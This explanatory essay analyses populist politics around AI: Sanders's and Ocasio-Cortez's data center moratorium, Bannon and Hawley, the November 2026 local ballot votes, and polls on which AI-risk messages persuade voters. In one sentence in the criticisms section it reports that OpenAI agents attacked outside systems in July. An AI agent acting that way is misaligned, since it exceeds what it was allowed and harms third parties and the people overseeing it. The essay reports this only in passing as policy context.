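Many researchers start from a definition in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) by the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde. He describes populism as a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Because the division is moral, populists accuse the elite of betraying the people, not just of making mistakes. By "thin" Mudde means that populism includes few positions on policies such as taxes and immigration. Politicians have to take those from socialism, nationalism or another set of ideas, so two populists can blame the same elite but disagree about most other things.

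A policy can be popular without being populist. Most Americans want safety rules for AI, but they may want them to prevent accidents, just as they want trucks to have brakes. Ordinary regulation of business assumes only that a company's interests sometimes conflict with the public's. People who object to a building near their homes may just dislike the noise, and would object just as much if a charity were building it.

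A reader can test a speech with three questions:

1. Does the speaker treat the people as a single group that wants the same thing?
2. Does the speaker accuse an elite of wronging them?
3. Does the speaker conclude that the people's will should prevail over the elite's?

If the answer to each question is yes, the speech is populist. Another useful test is how much of the argument remains once the elite is removed from it. Two statements in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, show the difference. Representative Greg Casar complains that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck," an argument that would be just as strong if every AI executive behaved well. Sanders's argument depends on an elite, because he objects to leaving the future of humanity to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and says that people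 everywhere "must determine that future."

A speech can pass the test and still be right, since an elite can be corrupt. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, cites a Navigator Research poll in which 65 percent of voters endorsed a description of AI executives as "part of a corrupt elite" that makes its money from harmful and addictive products. Winsor is urging Democrats to take up the issue, and people tend to agree when a pollster reads them a long accusation. Still, the poll question is close to a direct measure of Mudde's second element.

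### Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez: workers against oligarchs

Sen. Bernie Sanders speaks for working people against a named elite. In *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, from his Senate office, he accuses "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades," including Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, of rushing to replace human workers. The report's estimate that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years came from a model based on ChatGPT, so it is a rough guess at best. In an op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders explains the motive by writing that an employer who installs AI can cut labor costs by 80 to 90 percent, and that the machines will not need health care or form a union.

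David Sacks reasons about Anthropic in much the same way, by working out what its leaders stand to gain. But Sacks uses the motive as a reason to doubt their warnings, while Sanders treats the warnings as admissions. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens with pages of findings, most of which are statements about AI by executives and scientists. It also lists the personal fortunes of five of the executives and founders, which total about $1.6 trillion.

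An admission is convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, and some of these admissions probably did not. The bill lists Musk's prediction that "Working will be optional" among warnings of catastrophe, though it sounds at least as much like a promise to people who might buy his robots. Sanders does not address the possibility that a frightening forecast is also a sales pitch.

The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models. It covers sites used for AI "at scale," and also sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

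- the federal government approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the gains, with policies to prevent job displacement;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- affected communities can accept or reject each project;
- the projects create union jobs.

Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. These conditions are so broad that the "reasonable pause" Sanders promises could last many years, because nobody knows how to guarantee that AI will not displace workers.

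Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24, with nine co-sponsors. The harms she lists are more immediate than those Sanders lists. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), she cites the immigration agency ICE working with AI companies to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. "We must choose humanity over profit," she says. Her office took most of its summary of the bill from *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), but replaced the March text's reference to protecting "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability." She still mentions "existential harm," so the change may be one of emphasis, but it puts her nearer to the AI-ethics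 critics.

The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September would create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, and pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place. Companies that violated the pause would face a "corporate death penalty," presumably forced dissolution. Sanders describes the problem in populist terms and says the people must decide, but his remedy relies largely on a regulator and its expert advisers.

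Sanders's plan for public ownership follows more directly from his account of the elite. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity," so the wealth from it should not belong only to "moguls" such as Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them.

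The Center Square reports that Sanders expects the fund to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A $7 trillion fund would hold roughly $20,600 for each of about 340 million people, so it would need a return of about 5 percent to make that payment. It would reach that size only if the companies were worth about $14 trillion in total. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty," and others warned that it would drive AI companies abroad. Sanders could answer that a tax paid in shares takes no cash out of the business, but investors in the next start-up might still worry that Congress would do it again. His proposed pause on advanced AI also conflicts with the fund, because it would probably cut the value of the shares meant to fund the dividend.

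### Bannon and Hawley: nation, family and human dignity

Bannon uses the word "oligarchs" as freely as Sanders does, but he defines the people as American citizens and their opponents as both the Chinese Communist Party and a domestic elite in Silicon Valley. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, he has publicly backed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium and campaigned against the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. He sets aside his differences with the two lawmakers on immigration because he thinks "none of that other stuff" will matter if the country gets AI wrong.

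Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri makes the argument about human dignity more fully. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he argued that American ideals could not coexist with what he called a transhumanist revolution, meaning an attempt to use technology to overcome human limits. He said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. Hawley objects partly because workers would lose wages, and partly because he thinks the people building AI regard ordinary human beings as something to improve on or replace.

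His bills are less sweeping than his speeches, and he wrote several with Democrats. The three described here do not depend on a populist view of elites. With Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut he proposed barring companies from offering AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners) to minors. Another bill with Blumenthal would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deploying them. With Dick Durbin of Illinois he proposed treating AI systems as products, so that people injured by them could sue the makers.

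| | The people | The elite | The harm | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Working people | Named billionaires and AI companies | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, loss of control over AI | Moratorium, superintelligence ban, new agency, public ownership |
| Ocasio-Cortez | The American people, especially those AI already harms | AI companies that put profit first | Surveillance, deepfakes, electric bills | Moratorium until Congress passes safeguards |
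| Bannon | American citizens | Silicon Valley oligarchs, with China as a foreign enemy | Lost work, dependence on the oligarchs, Chinese power | Executive action, a complete technology cutoff for China |
| Hawley | Workers, parents and children | Technology companies with transhumanist aims | Damage to human dignity, work and family | Liability, testing, limits on chatbots for minors |

Populist accounts of AI on the left and right overlap most on family and the value of work. Sanders usually talks about economics, but in an interview for The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* he regretted that many young people count AI companions among their closest friends. He also called work part of "human fulfillment," so losing it might harm people even if the government gave them enough to live on. A social conservative could say the same, and the belief is awkward for Sanders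 if he also hopes to pay people from an AI fund.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, an invitation-only conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter, organized the event. Other speakers included union leaders and Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy of Texas. Roy told the audience that "God gave us dominion over this planet."

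In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that regulating AI is neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie." Sanders also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want guardrails. Bannon said that "American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Both speeches were populist by the three-question test, and they were hard to tell apart on domestic power.

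Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating at home. Both were responding to the objection that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. A treaty would slow both countries, while cutting off chips might hold China back enough for the United States to slow down safely by itself. The plans are hard to combine because Beijing has less reason to sign a treaty with a government trying to cripple its industry.

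Sanders and Bannon are closer on chip exports than their speeches suggest. Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment, a ban that would almost certainly cover China. China could regain access under the bill by changing its laws, while Bannon offered it no way to do so.

Sanders and Bannon also want different branches of government to act. Sanders's plans all depend on Congress, though he said it had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." Bannon's program therefore depends on Trump, who calls the effort to limit AI a conspiracy.

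The harshest criticism of the event came from further left. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accuses Sanders of legitimizing the "fascist right" and notes that rich men funded the organization whose speakers denounced oligarchs. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. The funding is fair to raise with anyone who treats billionaires' money as proof of bad faith. It is weaker evidence that the institute serves its donors' business interests, since a ban on superintelligence would hurt Musk's AI company. The assembly also produced a coalition of more than 50 organizations to lobby state legislatures in January 2027, but the coalition still has to decide what to ask for.

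### Populist language against regulation

Opponents of AI rules also describe a conflict between the people and an elite. When Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging "the startup ecosystem," he cast founders and small businesses as the people, and a rich laboratory working with officials in Democratic states as the elite. In November he drew a similar contrast between "big labs" and businesses with small models of their own. Opponents of rules also contrast ordinary users, who like their chatbots, with alarmed experts who want to decide what those users may have.

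Much of Sacks's argument does not depend on blaming an elite, since his point about fixed costs holds even if the large firm that proposed the rule meant well. His claim that Anthropic had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" is different because it accuses the company of secret intentions. Sacks is a wealthy investor who has worked in the White House, which makes him an unlikely champion of ordinary people, but Mudde's definition concerns what a speaker says, regardless of the speaker's wealth.

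Trump usually talks this way too, casting unnamed "negative forces" as the elite. On data centers he did nearly the reverse, telling the people that they were the problem. In a post at the end of August 2026, he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor." *Trump Can’t Stop the Populist Uprising Against Data Centers* (Lehmann, 2026) quotes him as warning his followers that if they killed the golden goose, "you will have only yourselves to blame." He added that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement." One user on his social network replied, "I'm already on water restriction." Still, Trump may have been right that some towns were turning down valuable investment.

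### Why data centers became the shared target

A data center is a large building with a known address, and it usually needs local permission, so anyone who is angry about AI, for whatever reason, can go to a meeting about the proposal. Model training is harder to oppose locally, because almost nobody can see it and a city council has no power to license a model.

The local complaints about data centers are practical. Residents told reporters about water, noise from cooling systems and generators, land use, and pressure on the power grid (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people raised utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on doors. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) traces much of the movement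 to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Musk's xAI facility. Those groups said companies put the burden on Black neighborhoods in particular, which is a more specific complaint than that of the populists, who treat the people as a single group.

The size of data centers explains some of the alarm. Meta plans one of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000. If it ran at full power all year, the data center would use about as much electricity as a million American homes.

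Whether a data center raises household bills depends on who pays for the new power plants and lines. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 5 billion. If serving it adds $300 million to the utility's costs and all customers pay the same rate, the price falls to about 8.7 cents, because the old costs are spread over more sales. If serving it adds $800 million, the price rises to 12 cents, and a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $200 more. A regulator could avoid that increase by charging the data center the full $800 million. Ocasio-Cortez's claim that data centers inflate bills can therefore be true in some places but not others, and a ban is not the only way to prevent the increase.

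The best case for data centers is also local. They bring construction work, investment and property taxes, and a town that refuses one may lose the taxes to the next county while its residents keep using AI. Fewer people accepted that argument as the year went on. Lehmann cites a Heatmap News poll in which support for a nearby data center fell from 43 percent to 15 percent in the year to late summer 2026, while opposition rose from 42 percent to 75 percent.

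Lehmann compares the movement to the original Populists, the American farmers of the late 19th century who fought the railroads and Standard Oil. Both movements oppose distant companies that take control of local resources. The Populist platform of 1892 demanded that the government own and run the railroads, and Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the AI companies is close to that tradition. But some towns want no data center at all, whereas the farmers could not reject the railroads because they depended on them to sell their crops.

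Similar disputes abroad suggest that people can oppose a data center without having any view about AI. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch farming municipality, approved plans for a huge Meta data center. A local party that opposed the project won the most seats in the March 2022 council election, and Meta dropped the plan that year, before ChatGPT existed. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, residents began campaigning in 2019 against a Google data center's planned water use. An environmental court ordered a partial review of its permit in 2024, and Google said it would redesign the project to use less water. Both disputes were about land, water and power, and had little or nothing to do with superintelligence.

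### The ballot measures of November 2026

In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* had counted at least five local measures on data centers for the year. On November 3 there were 41, in ten states, and data centers lost 40 of them. The measures asked for quite different things:

| Where | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | To ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
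| Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | To ban data centers outright |
| Seven Illinois measures | A mixture of moratoriums, restrictions and advisory votes against data centers |
| One community each in California and Florida | To ban new data centers |
| One community in Nevada | To reject a proposal to allow them in one area |
| One community in New Jersey | To oppose them in an advisory vote |
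| One community in Wisconsin | To require voter approval for any development over $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | To reject extra review of industrial projects, including data centers |

Mahoney writes that voters in every place except Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects. That is too strong, because some of the questions were only advisory, according to Trapnell. The Wisconsin measure bans nothing and would apply to a car factory as much as to a data center. A 25-megawatt cap also allows smaller data centers, though a project the size of Meta's in Piqua would exceed it 56 times over.

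The figure of 40 out of 41 comes from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker that labeled the possible outcomes of every measure "Restrict" or "Allow" to count differently worded questions together. This is a reasonable way to show which side won, but it can't show how many voters wanted a ban. Harwood's voters, for example, may have been thinking about red tape in general.

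The places that voted were also atypical, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and so came mostly from towns where people were already angry enough to collect signatures. But opposition extended beyond those towns. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

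Most of the measures do not meet the test for populism, since limiting megawatts does not involve accusing anyone. Piqua came closer because its voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project, although punishing officials for an unpopular decision is an ordinary use of elections.

These local decisions could still matter a great deal to AI companies. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, promised a moratorium until the state has laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Developers might build elsewhere, but finding new sites and grid connections takes time.

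### Doug Fiefia and technology money

In early 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill, an early target of its campaign against state rules. In his campaign for the state Senate, Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and money from "tech oligarchs," and he won in the June primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He said he would keep the same issues and focus if he changed chambers.

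Fiefia used the populists' portrayal of an elite to support a fairly modest measure, a transparency bill of the kind that many safety advocates and even some developers support. He defied both the White House and the industry's donors and still won a Republican contest, though voters may have liked him for reasons other than his attack on donors.

But in another Utah contest the same day in June, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, won without opposing Stratos, a proposed data center that had caused anger over its size and use of water. His challenger, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee, had tried to make the race about the project. Moore talked about national security and said local communities should have a say.

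### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that talk of oligarchs hides disagreement about what to do, and the record in Congress supports this. By September, Sanders's moratorium bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and the House version had the support of 14 Democrats. Bannon backed the idea, but no Republican legislator had signed on.

Populists can reply that a coalition needs much less agreement to stop something than to build it. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously without agreeing on any law to put in its place, and a town can turn down a data center while its residents disagree about why. Hawley's bills with Blumenthal and Durbin also show that left and right can draft remedies together when the harm is specific enough. This is a good reply on liability and children's chatbots, but nobody has given a comparable one on China or on who should own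 the companies.

A second objection is that populists treat higher electricity bills and the risk of an AI catastrophe as one problem. Under Sanders's moratorium, a developer could not build a data center until Congress had dealt with both electricity prices and "the future of humanity." But a developer could pay all of a data center's costs and still train a dangerous model there. A town that blocks a data center may save its water, but the same model could be trained elsewhere. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July ran on existing computers, so a ban on new construction would not have stopped them.

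Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would say that computing power connects the two problems, and that fewer data centers mean slower AI, which gives "democracy a chance to catch up." That is partly right. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so a national halt would surely slow them. But the effect would fade as training became more efficient, and the bill would let them keep everything they have already built. A moratorium is a blunt way to make AI safer, though it might be effective at giving Congress a reason to act, because the companies would want it lifted.

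The populists' best defense is that they drew attention to AI when experts had failed to. Researchers had warned about AI for years, but parties had largely ignored the subject. By September 2026, campaign ads criticizing data centers had appeared in more than 70 House and Senate races, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review cited by The Jerusalem Post. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centers, had moved to pause or restrict some of them. In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), the columnist Robert Reich explains the change by saying that AI has become "Exhibit A" for people who think the system is rigged against them.

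The experts deserve more credit than this defense gives them. Sanders's bills rely on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and on the companies' reports of what their agents had done. Without that material, he would have had a case about jobs and electricity but not about losing control of AI. Politicians have also responded mainly to the complaint that voters feel most directly. Abbott stopped permits for data centers, but that didn't require anyone to test a model. If utilities start charging data centers their full costs and electricity bills fall, safety advocates will learn how many of their new allies have other concerns about AI.

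## Which messages change what people think about AI

Opponents of data centers won nearly all of November's local votes with mostly practical complaints. People who worry more about an AI catastrophe want to know whether their arguments can persuade voters too. Pollsters and academics have tested many such arguments, but they don't all mean the same thing when they report that a message works.

A message can change what people believe about a risk, such as how likely AI is to cause a disaster, or whether they support a policy, such as required safety tests. It can also change the issue's salience, or how much it matters to them, or make them more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or voting for a different candidate. One of these changes can happen without the others, so someone convinced by a lecture that AI may kill everyone can still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

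### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey ran in October 2025 and included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

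The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw 15 different random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Having to choose prevented participants from giving every message the same high rating. On average, each person saw every message about three times, for a total of roughly 3,500 showings per message across the whole sample. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

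Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality and mental health, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

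These scores measure the messages only relative to one another, so a message can win because the other three on the screen were worse. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so it can't show how many more petition signatures a message about jobs would gain than one about extinction. Battiston and colleagues included such a group and found that their warning about job losses did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach's focus groups are consistent with that result. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

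The results also depend on the choice of messages. One line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and with only three messages per theme, a badly written line about extinction could have done the same to its theme. The researchers also left out privacy. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters judged AI's effect on privacy even more harshly than its effect on jobs (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

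Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They say they have not tested these explanations for AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't fully explain the failure, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did better. Being able to picture the danger, as people can with a bomb, may matter more.

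Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to involve the public in AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take extinction seriously themselves, so the result is awkward for their cause and therefore more credible. But Seismic's earlier polling had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the new study supports that strategy. The authors hope that anger about harm to children will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

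### Quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked American voters whether they agreed with real statements by five public figures, without saying who had made them. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results from a survey of almost 6,200 people.

| Speaker | What the statement claims | Agree |
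|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Scientific progress driven by AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country should cut red tape so its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

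The test measures agreement with a statement, which is closest to belief. The pope's lead is not very informative, because hardly anyone opposes moral discernment and even an AI company could endorse it. Hawley's result is more informative, because his accusation is harsh and disputable. It fell short of a majority but still drew more agreement than any of the three statements in favor of AI. Only 18 percent disagreed with Altman's statement, compared with 31 percent for Andreessen's. Praise for what AI might do for science seems to be better received than praise for AI itself.

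Hawley's theme may also work outside the United States. *UK Compass*, an analysis of British voters with a focus on the Labour Party's losses, tested several ways of presenting AI regulation. Only the promise to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK.

Removing the names lets researchers compare the words without the speakers' reputations affecting the results. But voters usually know who is talking, and many would react differently to Sacks's sentence if they knew it came from a Trump ally.

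Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring action with an experiment about candidates. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, choosing the party and the position at random. They subtracted the share of respondents who said this made them less likely to vote for the candidate from the share who said it made them more likely to. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting federal preemption of state AI laws hurt Republican candidates among voters on both sides in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. It did not hurt Republican candidates elsewhere, and Republican voters in the most Democratic states favored candidates who supported preemption.

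That last result contradicts Toscano and Stone's conclusion that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners." The experiment probably also exaggerates how much AI affects votes, because the only fact respondents knew about the candidate besides party was about AI. In a real election they would also know the candidate's record and positions on taxes and abortion. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's predictions of their own votes with some skepticism.

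The institute had publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey. It says it tried to word every question neutrally, and cites as evidence some respondents' complaints that it favored the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence, because someone who hates AI may think even a neutral question favors the industry. The random assignment is a better reason to trust the comparison between candidates.

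### How the question changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, reports on an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. These questions measure support for policies.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The highest figure came from a question in which voters chose between two approaches. Under "no regulation," companies that make AI models would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails," companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. Voters preferred guardrails by 78 percent to 8, with 14 percent unsure.

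The lowest figure, 59 percent support, came from a question about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release. Before answering, voters read that supporters thought this would catch serious risks, and that critics thought it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. Of those asked, 23 percent were opposed and 18 percent were unsure.

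The two questions differ in at least three ways. For the high figure, respondents chose between a policy and a fairly extreme alternative, while for the low one they simply supported or opposed a policy. Only the question behind the low figure includes an argument against oversight. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached," but the guardrails option mentions no drawback. The policies also differ, because one puts duties on companies and the other gives the government a job.

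A third question, about a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release, helps to separate these effects. It included arguments on both sides, and 71 percent of respondents supported the bill, so changing who does the testing may account for much of the gap. Among Democrats, 72 percent supported company testing but only 56 percent supported government testing, while Republican support fell from 72 percent to 65. Many Democrats may have been thinking about who would run the government tests, since the Trump administration was in office in June 2026.

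Two other comparisons are cleaner because the pollsters kept nearly the same wording for one option and changed only the alternative.

| Option | Alternative | Support for the option |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| The same ban | Regulatory guardrails | 21% |
| A ban on new data centers in the community | Data centers with no AI rules | 57% |
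| The same ban | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% |

A campaigner for a ban on more powerful AI can truthfully cite the 63 percent figure, and an opponent the 21 percent figure. Most of these voters seem to want limits short of a ban. Few ballots in the November votes against data centers offered anything like the guardrails option, so some people who voted for bans might have accepted a data center with conditions.

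The institute's most dramatic finding is that 86 percent of voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. But voters were only asked whether they agreed with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. Support would probably fall if pollsters also described the drawbacks or said who would control the switch. Still, voters preferred oversight to the alternative by at least five to two in all eight versions, so the wording mostly affects how large the majority is, not whether there is one.

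Sponsors can influence a poll without falsifying anything by choosing which alternatives to offer and which results to put first. For example, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, reported answers to two questions about AI in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Only 18 percent of respondents were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 39 percent were pessimistic, but 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent were pessimistic.

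In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include technology companies, called the report a Democratic messaging document. It objected to a question that made people choose between helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, even if companies profited while eliminating jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58 percent to 20. The objection is fair, since a government could fund retraining and encourage innovation at the same time. But ITIF cited the 44 to 41 split as the public's actual sentiment and ignored the far more pessimistic answers to the other question on the same slide.

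Blue Rose also combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One sample script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. It also promises viewers a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing their homes. If the script changed votes, these promises may have mattered more than the warning. The experiments measure support for a party, so they do not show whether viewers wanted AI regulation after watching.

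### What people choose when the features vary

A conjoint experiment can show which parts of a policy matter to people without asking them directly. The researcher shows each person pairs of invented proposals, with several features varied at random, and asks them to choose one from each pair. Because the other features even out across thousands of choices, the researcher can estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it.

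*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

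People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same goal in roughly 43 percent of pairs. When the goals differed, about 60 percent chose safety, by a rough calculation. Preferences for government over company rules, and for international over national ones, were about a quarter as strong. Americans also preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

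Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between left and right on any of the three features, although they had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government rules. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This suggests that a message that makes AI seem riskier could also increase support for safety rules, but the experiment can't establish that because the researchers randomly assigned the proposals, not people's beliefs about AI.

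The finding about ideology is also narrow, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, and their proposals carried no party labels. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) grouped 1,506 respondents to a 2023 telephone survey in Germany by how they intended to vote, and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. Both results could be right, because people's economic views may have little effect on their opinions about AI even if they take cues from the party they support.

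Lundgren and Tallberg are academics at Swedish universities with no campaign to support. Before people chose, they described the benefits and risks of AI at similar length, and they worded the options in parallel. The resulting question was abstract, so people could prefer "safety" to "innovation" without considering a particular law that delays a particular medicine.

### Whether talk of catastrophe persuades

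Headlines warning of catastrophe changed beliefs at least slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and a longer argument may do more. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections for another 35 before taking audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

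Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which the paper reports as an increase from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

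The audience was unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. People who had just heard a speaker predict extinction may also have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a month. Soares was testing his own persuasiveness, so he had an interest in the result. The audience survey is fair evidence that an hour of argument can change the beliefs of newcomers who choose to attend, but weak evidence about everyone else.

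After the talk, 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, up from 93 percent. People could agree without ranking AI above anything else they cared about, so this question doesn't necessarily measure salience.

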